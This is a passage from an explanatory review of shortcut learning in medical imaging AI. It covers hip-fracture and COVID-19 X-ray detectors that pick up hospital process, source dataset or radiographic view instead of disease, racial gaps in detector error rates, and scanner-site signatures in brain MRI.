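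At the cut-off chosen in Adelaide, the network caught 95.5% of fractures there but only 75% at Stanford. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to lower the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001 to catch more than 95% at Stanford. The network still ranked the Stanford images well, but its scores had shifted. Acquisition shift or differences between the patients could have caused this, and the test cannot separate the two.

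### Counting the same evidence twice

If a predictor relies on the urgency of the order, a doctor who already knows the order was urgent gains less from its prediction than one would expect from its AUC. The doctor may also count the urgency twice and so become overconfident.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to a fracture. It is the probability of seeing the evidence in someone with a fracture, divided by the probability of seeing it in someone without one. Multiplying the odds of fracture by this ratio gives the new odds. When there are two pieces of evidence, the second ratio has to take the first into account:

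odds after both = starting odds × LR(urgent order) × LR(model's alarm, given an urgent order)

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Doctors mark the order as urgent for 80% of the patients with a fracture and 20% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds for a patient with an urgent order are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

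Suppose a model raises an alarm for exactly those images that came from urgent orders. Across all 1,000 patients, the alarm also has a likelihood ratio of 4. But every patient with an urgent order gets an alarm, with or without a fracture. For a doctor who has seen the urgent order, the alarm's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of a fracture stays at 31%. A doctor who assumes that the alarm is new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, gets 16 to 9, and believes that the probability is 64%.

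That belief would be correct if the model had detected signs in the bone that were unrelated to urgency and had the same likelihood ratio of 4. The doctor sees the same alarm in both cases, so cannot tell which probability is right. Doctors are most likely to need help when the X-ray is unclear. They usually already know about the fall and the urgent order then, but lack evidence about the bone.

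Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with Naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a single model that learned from the image and the records together and could allow for the overlap:

| Information combined | Records alone | Image added as if independent | Image and records modelled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and patient traits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
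| Image, patient traits and hospital process | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Ignoring the overlap lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the image still helped. However, AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. In the invented example, double counting more than doubles the stated probability for urgent patients but leaves them ranked above everyone else, so the AUC does not change. The simulation could therefore miss much of the harm to a doctor deciding whether a probability of 31% or 64% justifies another scan.

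Radiologists do seem to make the mistake of treating an AI's prediction as independent of their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Judged against a panel of five specialists, their assessments were more accurate on average when they had the history. The AI predictions did not improve average accuracy, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the model of belief that best fitted the results, radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI too little weight. The AI's prediction and the radiologist's own information inevitably overlapped because both were based partly on the same X-ray. The experiment did not test whether the AI had inferred anything about hospital process.

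Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that the value of an AI's advice is how much it could improve a decision beyond what the person already knows, which may be far less than its value alone. In a follow-up, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much weight each source should get when the evidence follows a bell curve. If the person and the AI have equally strong evidence and share a fraction λ of it, each source's log likelihood ratio should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). This weight falls from 1 with no overlap to 1/2 with complete overlap, where two likelihood ratios of 4 combine to give 4.

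The same analysis shows that a stronger AI can make a person less accurate when the overlap is large, because more shared evidence is counted twice. Giving the AI too little weight can partly cancel this error, but it is an unreliable safeguard because a doctor who discounts every alarm also discounts those based on a visible fracture.

### When hospital information is a legitimate predictor

Some hospital process information is real evidence of a fracture. For example, a doctor's decision to order an urgent X-ray reflects an examination of the patient. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital laboratory tests in which the timing of the order often predicted death better than the result did. They also argue that a fully autonomous model can benefit from such information, and that in this case it doesn't matter whether anyone knows the model is using it.

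The first part of that reply is sound where the link between hospital process and disease is stable. If the aim is to rank patients at one hospital by risk, and no doctor will add the same process information later, ignoring that information would waste evidence. But it does matter whether staff know that the model relies on the link, because otherwise they have no reason to check it after replacing a scanner or changing the rules for urgent orders. The link can also differ between hospitals. About 4% of the Mount Sinai emergency patients in the study had a fracture, a third of the rate in Adelaide, so coming from an emergency department indicates a different fracture risk at each hospital.

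A model that relies on scanner and order priority can fail some patients even when the association of these factors with fracture is stable. Someone with a broken hip whose doctor did not suspect a fracture may get a routine order and an X-ray on an outpatient machine. The model will give that patient a low fracture score, although such patients would benefit most from a second check of the image.

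It is safer to give a model this information as explicit inputs. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* describes a model that predicts who will break a hip from Swedish national registry data, without any images. It reached an AUC of 0.89 over one year, and a version with only 35 variables reached 0.88. Because the inputs are listed, a doctor can see which facts the estimate already includes. For X-rays, Badgeley and colleagues similarly propose a combined model that reports separately how much of the risk comes from the image and how much from the records. That separation would work only if the image part did not itself contain information about the scanner or the urgency of the order, so developers would still have to test it on matched patients.

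## Identifying the source dataset in COVID-19 radiograph studies

In the pneumonia and hip-fracture studies, every hospital had X-rayed people both with and without the condition. In early 2020, however, researchers trained many COVID-19 detection networks on diseased images from one collection and healthy images from others, so a network could reach an AUC of 1 just by identifying which collection an image came from.

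This arrangement also rules out the usual checks. Zech and colleagues could compare the pooled AUC with the AUC within each hospital, but an AUC cannot be calculated for a collection that contains only diseased patients. Researchers also cannot equalise the disease rates by discarding images, or match each diseased patient with a healthy one from the same source. Every training image's source indicates whether the patient has COVID-19, so a network can fit the labels equally well by identifying the source or detecting the disease.

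### How researchers combined the collections

Maguolo and Nanni (2020) reviewed several of these datasets in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. Most took their COVID-19 images from one public repository, which then held 144 frontal chest X-rays contributed by doctors around the world. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection on Kaggle, a data-science website, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle collection consists of children's X-rays, so the network may have learned to tell children from adults.

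Some teams collected their own images and got more modest results. An Italian network trained on 250 people with COVID-19 and 250 without it reached an AUC of 0.80. A Spanish network was 97% accurate for severe cases, 88% for moderate and 66% for mild, and could not detect the disease in people without symptoms. A network that responds to lung damage would probably show this decline, but so might one that responds to any differences in how hospitals X-ray their sickest patients.

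DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited COVID-19 detectors on a larger scale. They designed a network representative of those in dozens of studies and then varied it slightly, because randomness in training can lead one design to different solutions. They audited hundreds of models, which did worse on new datasets, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, said the models relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. Unfamiliar images can also lower a model's score, so the researchers then looked for the shortcuts directly.

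### Blacking out the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested the data more directly by hiding the part of each image that shows the disease. They used the COVID-19 repository, the Kaggle collection and two of the large public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They resized each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square over the centre. The square was up to 300 pixels wide, enough to cover 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to identify each image's collection from the remaining border. As far as the records allowed, they kept each doctor's uploads on the same side of the train-test split, so that the network could not succeed by recognising the doctor's hospital.

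In a second version, they cropped the images to similar proportions and evened out the contrast, in case either of these gave the collection away. In a third, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from all others, but left one of the other collections out of training. They then tested whether the network could distinguish that unfamiliar collection from new COVID-19 images. The lungs stayed hidden throughout, so a network with no other clues would score about 0.5. These are the AUCs for separating the COVID-19 images from each of the other collections:

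| Other collection | Centre blacked out | Cropped and contrast evened out as well | Other collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.62 |
| Kaggle (children) | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0.36 |

Evening out the images barely lowered the AUCs. Leaving a collection out of training lowered them much more, but the AUC of 0.36 does not show that the shortcut had gone, because a shortcut can push the AUC below chance on new data. Maguolo and Nanni think the network had learned what NIH and CheXpert images look like and treated everything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays differed from those two collections even more than the COVID-19 images did, so they got higher COVID-19 scores.

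Researchers still use datasets whose classes come from different sources. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public brain-tumour MRI collection that takes its tumour-free scans from one source and its tumour scans from others. A small classifier using only information from the file headers separated the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). On a chest X-ray collection, the same method scored 99.2% within the training images but 49.6%, which is chance level, on the official test images. Relying on this shortcut can therefore raise a model's official test score on the brain scans but not on the chest X-rays.

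### What the blacked-out images prove

The control shows that a network can get a high score on such a dataset without seeing most of the lungs, so a high score is not evidence that it can recognise COVID-19. Like any site classifier, though, the control shows only that clues to the source are present, and a detector trained on whole images may still use the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni add that their result is a minimum. The black square also hides any traces of the source in the centre of the image, so a network that sees the whole image may identify the collection even more easily.

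The control also does not show that the clues in the border come from the machine. The border can include tubes and wires, as well as the patient's shoulders, arms and upper abdomen, which reveal something about age and build. In the Kaggle comparison, the network could have identified the collection from children's bones alone.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (*Mask of truth*, 2024) hid the lungs in 93,203 images from the Spanish PadChest collection. All of these images come from one hospital, so recognising the collection could not help a network detect disease. Networks trained on images with a rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 and 0.72. Those details could account for part of the networks' performance,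 but probably not all of it.

A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images with the lungs removed found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. The networks evidently used something that doctors do not normally look for, but it could still have been information about the patient. For example, a pacemaker in the image contributed to one network's prediction of an enlarged heart. The pacemaker is a fact about the patient, not an acquisition signature, although it does not show the heart's size.

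Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on whole X-rays on altered ones. The networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This test comes closer to showing what a detector uses, because the detector stays the same. But a lungs-only image lacks the heart and the edges of the lungs, where fluid collects, and it looks unlike any training image.

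Images with the lungs covered can still contain signs of disease. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* notes that a fixed square leaves some lung visible in some patients. That study instead used software to trace and hide the lungs. But pneumonia blurs the edges of the lungs, so the software may trace sick lungs differently, and the shape of the black area would then reveal the disease. The researchers replaced the traced shapes with rectangles large enough to cover the lungs and found no significant difference on the one collection they checked.

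However, a network can use the size of the visible area as a clue to the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues ran a similar test on eye photographs, using a network trained on images that showed only the optic disc, the area doctors examine for glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the network's AUC rose to 1.

### Hiding everything except the lungs

Dack and Dai's experiments on the four large public collections show that the traces of a collection are not only in the border, so cropping to the lungs does not remove them all. Before the pandemic, *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias* (2019) had already described a classifier trained to distinguish three of the four collections.

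Dack and Dai prepared four versions of each radiograph. The first was a crop around the lungs with the top corners covered. The second kept the lungs, heart and main vessels and blacked out everything else. The third contained only filled shapes for 14 structures, and the fourth only their outlines. They trained three kinds of network on each version. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of a collection's images that the network identifies) and precision (the share of its guesses for that collection that are correct). Random guessing would score about 25%.

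| What the network saw | ResNet-50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the lungs, corners covered | 99.3% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Lungs, heart and main vessels only | 99.0% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Filled shapes | 86.6% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Outlines | 88.6% | 86.3% | 61.3% |

Maguolo and Nanni's network could identify the source dataset with most of the lungs hidden, and these networks could identify it from images that showed little besides the lungs. Neither cropping an image to the lungs nor hiding them removes the signature of its source.

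### Which explanations survive

Metal markers and printed text cannot explain the result, because the second version of the images removes nearly everything outside the lungs and heart. The direction of the X-ray beam, which can differ between collections, is not a necessary clue either. Rafferty and Rajan used only images in which the beam entered through the back, and their classifier correctly identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. However, neither experiment removed both clues, because Rafferty and Rajan's images still contained text and Dack and Dai sampled from all frontal images.

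Very fine traces, such as sensor noise or compression blocks, probably contribute but are not essential. Dack and Dai shrank the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels, which should remove most such detail, and the score fell only from 99.3% to 93.7%.

Dack and Dai conclude that the network identifies the source dataset mainly from brightness and texture, and that anatomy is largely irrelevant. Their evidence is that the network still scored 97.8% after they cut each image into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the overall layout of the chest. But each patch still contains small pieces of anatomy. Shuffling every pixel removes those too, and it lowered the score much further, to 57.8% for the images of lungs and heart alone. Anatomy may contribute even to this score, because everything else in those images is black, so the number of black pixels indicates how much of the picture the organs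 fill.

The high scores on outlines, which preserve only shape, are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. It seems more likely that the collections differ in several ways, so a network that can't use one clue can use another. This would also explain why training with 13 kinds of random change to brightness and texture reduced the score by only one percentage point.

Differences between the patients are one of the remaining clues, but they are too small to explain near-perfect scores on their own. In the images that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of the PadChest patients were over 65, compared with 32% in CheXpert and 12% in the NIH collection. If a network classified patients perfectly as under 40, 40 to 65, or older, and had to identify the collection based only on age group, its best strategy would be to label the two younger groups NIH and the oldest PadChest. With equal numbers of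 images from the three collections, it would be right 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sex, build and illness would improve its accuracy, but they also overlap heavily between hospitals.

The remaining explanations are how each hospital positions its patients and processes its images, and how curators later prepared the files. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the public collections, because each collection comes from a single hospital or hospital system and was prepared differently. For example, another group had already converted Dack and Dai's copy of PadChest to smaller images. Separating the two explanations would require original files from several hospitals that one team had prepared in the same way.

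COVID-19 datasets provide some evidence that the way a dataset is prepared affects the shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness between diseased and healthy images. The networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled. They detected neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, two of which drew on several institutions. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, but combining images from several hospitals does not inevitably create a difference in sharpness or contrast between diseased and healthy images.

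## Portable and fixed chest radiography

Hospitals also differ in how often they use portable machines to X-ray patients in bed. The beam from these machines usually enters through the front of the chest instead of the back. It entered through the front in 85% of CheXpert's frontal X-rays of adults but only 16% of PadChest's, according to counts in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025). With equal numbers from each collection, someone who knew only the beam's direction could tell which collection an X-ray came from about 84% of the time. Within a single hospital, the beam's direction is also related to how ill the patient is, so a network can use it as a shortcut for predicting disease.

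### What changes at the bedside

In a fixed X-ray room, a patient who can stand usually faces the detector, with the X-ray tube behind them. Radiographers call this the posterior-anterior (PA) view because the beam travels from back to front. At the bedside, they slide the detector behind the patient's back and aim the tube from the front, which gives an anterior-posterior (AP) view.

The X-ray tube is also often closer to the detector in portable radiography. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* (2022) recommends a distance of 40 to 72 inches (102 to 183 cm) for an upright patient, as close to 72 as possible. Unresponsive patients may be imaged lying flat or half-raised, at a distance of 40 inches or more.

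Both changes make the heart look bigger. An X-ray image is a shadow, and a shadow grows as the object moves away from the screen or the lamp moves closer to the object:

magnification = D / (D − d)

A chest radiograph magnifies the heart's width by D/(D − d), where D is the distance from the tube to the detector and d is the distance from the heart to the detector. In a PA view with the tube at 183 cm, a hypothetical heart 13 cm wide and 8 cm from the detector casts a shadow 13.6 cm wide. Turning the patient around for an AP view might move the heart to 15 cm from the detector, which widens the shadow to 14.2 cm. Moving the tube in to 102 cm widens it further, to 15.2 cm. *CARE-X* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading radiographs, therefore uses different cut-offs for AP and PA images when judging whether the heart or the central part of the chest is too wide.

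The patient's posture also affects the image. Fluid in the chest collects at the bottom when the patient sits up and spreads out behind the lungs when the patient lies flat, so the same amount of fluid looks different.

Portable images also tend to have less contrast. Some X-rays bounce off tissue and reach the detector at the wrong angle, which adds haze. A grid of thin strips in front of the detector can block much of this scatter, but it has to line up accurately with the tube. This is hard to do around a hospital bed, so mobile units rarely use a grid, as Targett, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enhanced visualization of mobile chest X-ray images in the intensive care setting*. Tube voltage also differs because of the grid. The American guideline recommends 70 to 100 kilovolts for adults without a grid and allows more with one.

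Some manufacturers sell software that estimates the scatter and subtracts it. Targett and colleagues, some of whom worked for one such company, tested its product on 30 intensive-care X-rays. Six doctors found the tubes, the bones and the area behind the heart easier to see, but the lungs no clearer. Philips and Samsung estimate scatter in other ways, so the correction can leave a trace of how the image was acquired.

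### Who gets a portable X-ray

The American guideline lists the main reasons for a portable X-ray: the patient is critically ill or unstable, cannot travel to the department, depends on life-support devices, or has just had a procedure that might have punctured a lung. Because of this choice of patients, portable images would show sicker people even if the equipment were identical. The two types of image would also differ if staff X-rayed one person both ways within a few minutes, even though the disease was the same. Castro and colleagues call this second kind of difference acquisition shift.

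Tubes and wires mostly reflect which patients were imaged. They are in or on the patient, so better image processing will not remove them, and they reveal what doctors already know. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. A network trained to find collapsed lungs can learn to find drains. It then does best on patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

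### Recognising the view

Networks recognise the view almost perfectly. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained one on CheXpert and PadChest and tested it on 87,510 X-rays from an institution that had contributed to neither. Its AUC was 1.00 for each of the AP, PA and lateral views. The institution's records were less reliable, and two radiologists had to correct the recorded view for 3.3% of the images. Hosch (2021) also found that view classifiers could expose wrong labels in the test data.

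These scores are for view, not for whether the machine was portable. Public collections often record only the view, and an AP image may not be portable, because staff can also take one in a fixed room if the patient cannot stand. Some studies do record the machine type. *Sensitivity and Specificity Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Detection of Pneumoperitoneum* (2020), on finding free air in the abdomen, compared portable and fixed images.

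At some hospitals, the labels for view, posture and equipment cannot be separated. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* used images from an emergency department where every PA image showed a patient standing at a fixed Siemens unit and every AP image showed a patient lying down in front of a portable Carestream unit. A network trained on that department's images to identify the view could succeed by recognising the posture or the manufacturer. Portable images can also differ between departments, since Zech and colleagues' network could tell which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray.

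Hosch concluded that the networks identified the view from anatomical landmarks that human experts also use. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, found a less clear pattern when they mapped the pixels that mattered most. Side markers and printed words contributed (portable machines may stamp "PORTABLE" on the image), but so did pixels all over the picture, including the lungs, so covering the text would not hide the view. Even a network trained only on everyday photographs placed AP and PA images in different regions of its internal features.

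### Training a pneumonia detector to ignore the view

Janizek and colleagues suspected that radiographic view was one reason pneumonia detectors fail at new hospitals. They held back some of the 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert for testing, trained on the rest, and used MIMIC-CXR as the outside hospital. The same program had labeled both collections from the written reports, which removes one of the problems in Zech and colleagues' study.

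In CheXpert, the label "pneumonia" was more common on PA images (3.9%) than on AP images (2.1%), even though patients who get portable X-rays are usually sicker. Janizek and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps many bedside X-rays were routine checks on tubes, and the reports did not mention pneumonia. A network that learned to associate PA images with pneumonia at Stanford could be wrong elsewhere.

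They first tested whether an ordinary detector's output depended on the view. They trained a second, small network to guess the view from the detector's pneumonia score alone, a single number per image, and it did much better than chance. As a comparison, they repeated the test with the patient's sex, which a network can predict from the image with an AUC of 0.9997. Guesses of sex from the pneumonia score were no better than chance, presumably because pneumonia was equally common in men and women (2.4% in both), so the detector did not learn to use sex.

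The second network, known as an adversary, can also be part of the training:

1. Train the detector normally.
2. Hold the detector fixed and train the adversary to guess the view from the pneumonia score.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the detector on one small batch of images, rewarding it for correct pneumonia predictions and for making the adversary fail.
4. Train the adversary again on all the data, so that it can find any trace of the view that remains, and repeat the last two steps.

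In symbols, x is the image, y the pneumonia label, v the view and s the pneumonia score. The two networks minimise the averages of these losses:

adversary's loss = −log p(v | s)

detector's loss = −log p(y | x) + λ log p(v | s)

The last term is the adversary's loss with the sign reversed, so the detector's loss rises as the adversary gets better at predicting the view. The weight λ scales this term, and Janizek and colleagues set it to 1. Training has succeeded when the adversary's predictions are no better than those based only on the overall shares of AP and PA images.

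They compared this with three simpler remedies. Reweighting shows the network some images more often during training, so that view no longer predicts pneumonia. Matching achieves the same by discarding data, in this case 77,117 AP images without pneumonia. The third remedy gives the network the view as an extra input during training, then replaces it with the average value for every test image. These are the average AUCs over three training runs:

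| Training method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Matching | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lowered performance by 0.044 at the home hospital and raised it by 0.036 at the outside one. The pneumonia score no longer depended on the view, so the adversary could not guess the view from it. The network's last layer still separated AP and PA images, but along a direction almost unrelated to disease.

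The table is weaker evidence that view caused the original failure. Matching and reweighting also break the link between view and pneumonia in the training data, but both did worse than ordinary training at the outside hospital. Matching may have done worse because it discarded 35% of the images. Reweighting keeps every image but shows the network some of them repeatedly, and its results varied a lot between runs. Adversarial training may have helped for another reason, such as making the detector less confident in general. However, the AUC at the outside hospital did not improve (0.695) when the adversary guessed the patient's age instead of the view, which is evidence against this. The home scores are also uncertain because the test set had only 100 pneumonia images.

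### Changing how well the view predicts pneumonia

MIMIC-CXR had no view labels at the time, so Janizek and colleagues could not directly check how the detectors treated its AP and PA images. Instead, they varied the training data, much as Zech and colleagues had done with hospitals. They drew four sets of 20,000 CheXpert images, each half AP and half PA, with pneumonia in 5% of the images. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two views.

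A detector that responded only to pneumonia would still distinguish the views a little, because more of the PA patients have pneumonia. The last column below, calculated from those rates, gives the AUC for view if the detector were perfect, which is the most that pneumonia alone could separate the views.

| Pneumonia cases, PA to AP | Pneumonia AUC, MIMIC-CXR | View AUC from the pneumonia score | View AUC from pneumonia alone |
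|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.624 | 0.756 | 0.517 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.585 | 0.918 | 0.541 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.575 | 0.944 | 0.549 |

The gap between the last two columns is the best evidence in the study. At 10 to 1, the pneumonia score predicted the view very well, and real differences in pneumonia could explain almost none of that. The balanced set rules out the possibility that AP images got different scores merely because they look different. If that were the reason, the adversary should have succeeded there too, but it scored at chance.

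The falling AUC in MIMIC-CXR is consistent with this reliance being harmful. But, as in Zech and colleagues' experiment, the lopsided training sets also gave the detector a narrower range of pneumonia to learn from. The most extreme set contained only ten AP images with the disease.

Making the score independent of the view means that AP and PA patients must have the same distribution of pneumonia scores. This can reduce accuracy, because even a perfect detector would fail the requirement wherever pneumonia was more common at the bedside. In CheXpert the loss is probably small, since the rates above and Mitsuyama and colleagues' counts of the two views imply that a model that knew only the view would have an AUC of about 0.55. In a hospital where most pneumonia patients are too ill to leave their beds, the detector would have to score sick bedside patients too low or healthy patients in the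 X-ray room too high. A milder rule would require the same distribution of scores only among patients with the same diagnosis, which would allow for the difference in disease rates.

### View and errors between racial groups

The mix of AP and PA views can also differ between patient groups. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) counted AP and PA images by recorded race and ethnicity in one dataset. AP images made up 75.9% of the total for White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic or Latino patients.

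*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Judy Gichoya and colleagues, reported that networks can recognise patients' race from chest X-rays, with AUCs of about 0.98 in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The study used self-reported race, which it defines as a social category, not a biological one. One possible explanation for the result is that hospitals X-ray different groups differently. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the networks still worked when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. They also presumed that staff in the two collections took X-rays in the same way whatever the patient's race.

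The counts of AP and PA images make that presumption doubtful, but the differences are far too small to explain the networks' success. The view alone would separate White from Black patients with an AUC of 0.535, by the formula for a hospital-only model. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the networks' success to any single feature. The network could usually identify race from a ninth of the image, and it could still do so after either the coarse shapes or the fine detail had been filtered out.

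A modest difference in view could still affect how often a disease detector makes mistakes. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reports that underdiagnosis, meaning wrongly declaring a sick patient healthy, was more common for Black and Hispanic patients, among others. Such errors depend on the cut-off. According to Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, William Lotter reduced the gap between racial groups by choosing separate cut-offs for AP and PA images.

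In an invented example, a detector with a single cut-off catches 90% of sick patients on AP images and 60% on PA images. In one group, 75% of the sick patients have AP images, and in another 65% do. The detector catches 82.5% of the first group and 79.5% of the second, although its detection rate for each view is the same in both groups. Setting a separate cut-off for each view, so that the detector catches 80% on both, closes the gap. This requires knowing the view but not the patient's race, so mistakes in hospital records matter unless a network checks the view.

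In the example, the AP share differs by 10 points and detection differs by 30 points between the views. Multiplying these differences gives a gap of 3 points. A larger gap needs a cause other than view, or much larger differences in view.

Lotfinia and colleagues found larger gaps. They built 117 detectors, one for each of 13 chest findings on each of nine existing networks, and gave each detector a single cut-off. In both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, no detector's AUC differed significantly between racial groups, but the false-alarm rate did for 107 detectors in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The typical gap between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy images in MIMIC-CXR and 6 per 100 in CheXpert.

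White patients most often had the highest false-alarm rate in MIMIC-CXR, and Hispanic patients the lowest. Higher scores for bedside images would produce this order if the shares of AP images resemble those above, but the gap is too large to be explained this way. With those shares, even a detector that flagged every healthy AP image and no healthy PA image would produce a gap of only 10 per 100.

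Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the within-hospital racial differences in false alarms and found a significant difference for 114 of 117 detectors. The difference remained significant for 102 detectors when they compared only images with the same view, and for 88 when they also compared only patients in the same age band. Each restriction makes the groups smaller and a real difference harder to detect, so the falling count does not show how much of the gap is explained by view or age.

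Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical detector raised false alarms for 13% of healthy images from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients, but it caught only 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients. It seems to score Hispanic patients lower overall, so a single cut-off for all patients misses more of their disease.

The cause of the lower scores is still unclear. Balancing the races in the images used to train the underlying network did not remove the gap. The gap was about as large in detectors built on a network with random weights, so it does not depend on pretraining. The remaining possible causes are the patients, the labels, the final training step and the images. Holding the view constant does not control for differences in posture, distance, exposure or software between AP images.

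## Identifying the site from brain MRI after preprocessing and harmonisation

Brain MRI researchers often have to pool data from many centres, because one centre can rarely scan enough people, so they have tried hard to remove acquisition signatures. They begin with preprocessing, which puts every scan through the same cleaning and alignment steps. Many then add harmonisation, which uses each scan's known site to remove the remaining differences.

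### Two matched groups of healthy people

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, chose data in which the site should have been unusually hard to identify. They took 296 people from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, and matched them by age and sex with 296 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The participants were presumed healthy, and both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners, of different models but with very similar settings.

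The researchers then applied a standard sequence of preprocessing steps:

1. They turned all the scans to face the same way.
2. They removed the skull and everything else outside the brain.
3. They evened out the gradual changes in brightness that a scanner produces across an image.
4. They aligned each brain with a standard template. "Rigid" alignment only moves and rotates the brain, while "affine" alignment also stretches it to match the template's overall size and proportions.
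5. They rescaled the brightness so that every brain had the same average and the same spread.

The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half of the scans to identify which study each scan came from. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also tried grey matter maps made by two widely used programs, FAST and SPM12. These maps give the probability that each point in the brain is grey matter, so they should describe anatomy rather than brightness.

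| What the classifier saw | Alignment | Study correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessed scan | Rigid | 97.0% |
| Preprocessed scan | Affine | 98.8% |
| Grey-matter map, FAST | Rigid | 93.2% |
| Grey-matter map, SPM12 | Rigid | 80.2% |
| Grey-matter map, SPM12 | Local warping | 96.6% |

Aligning the scans more closely made it easier to identify which study each came from. Glocker and colleagues suggest that interpolation, which calculates values between the original points, may leave traces. Alignment also makes different people's brains look more alike, which could make the remaining scanner differences easier to detect.

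The two groups may still differ in health or education, but such differences are unlikely to explain 97% accuracy, so the scanners and their settings probably account for most of it.

### What this did to sex classification

Glocker and colleagues also trained random forests to tell men's brains from women's, and varied where the men and women came from:

| Data | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
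|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Both studies, sexes balanced | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Both studies, 80% one sex in one and 20% in the other | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the sex classifier was about as accurate as the site classifier, presumably because it was identifying the site. Pooling the studies did not cause this problem when the sexes were balanced.

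The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on only one study, so their drop in performance on the other study's scans did not come from using the site as a shortcut. The drop was larger after affine alignment, which removes differences in overall brain size. Brain size is a useful clue to sex and does not depend much on the scanner, while the subtler clues that remained transferred poorly.

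### Site information in brain measurements

Many brain studies analyse a list of measurements instead of the image. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (*Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, 2020) reduced scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies to the volumes of 55 brain structures and the thickness of 70 areas of the brain's surface. They used only a sample of each of the two largest studies so that these would not dominate. From these 125 measurements, a random forest identified the right study for 71.5% of healthy people, compared with 7.8% by chance.

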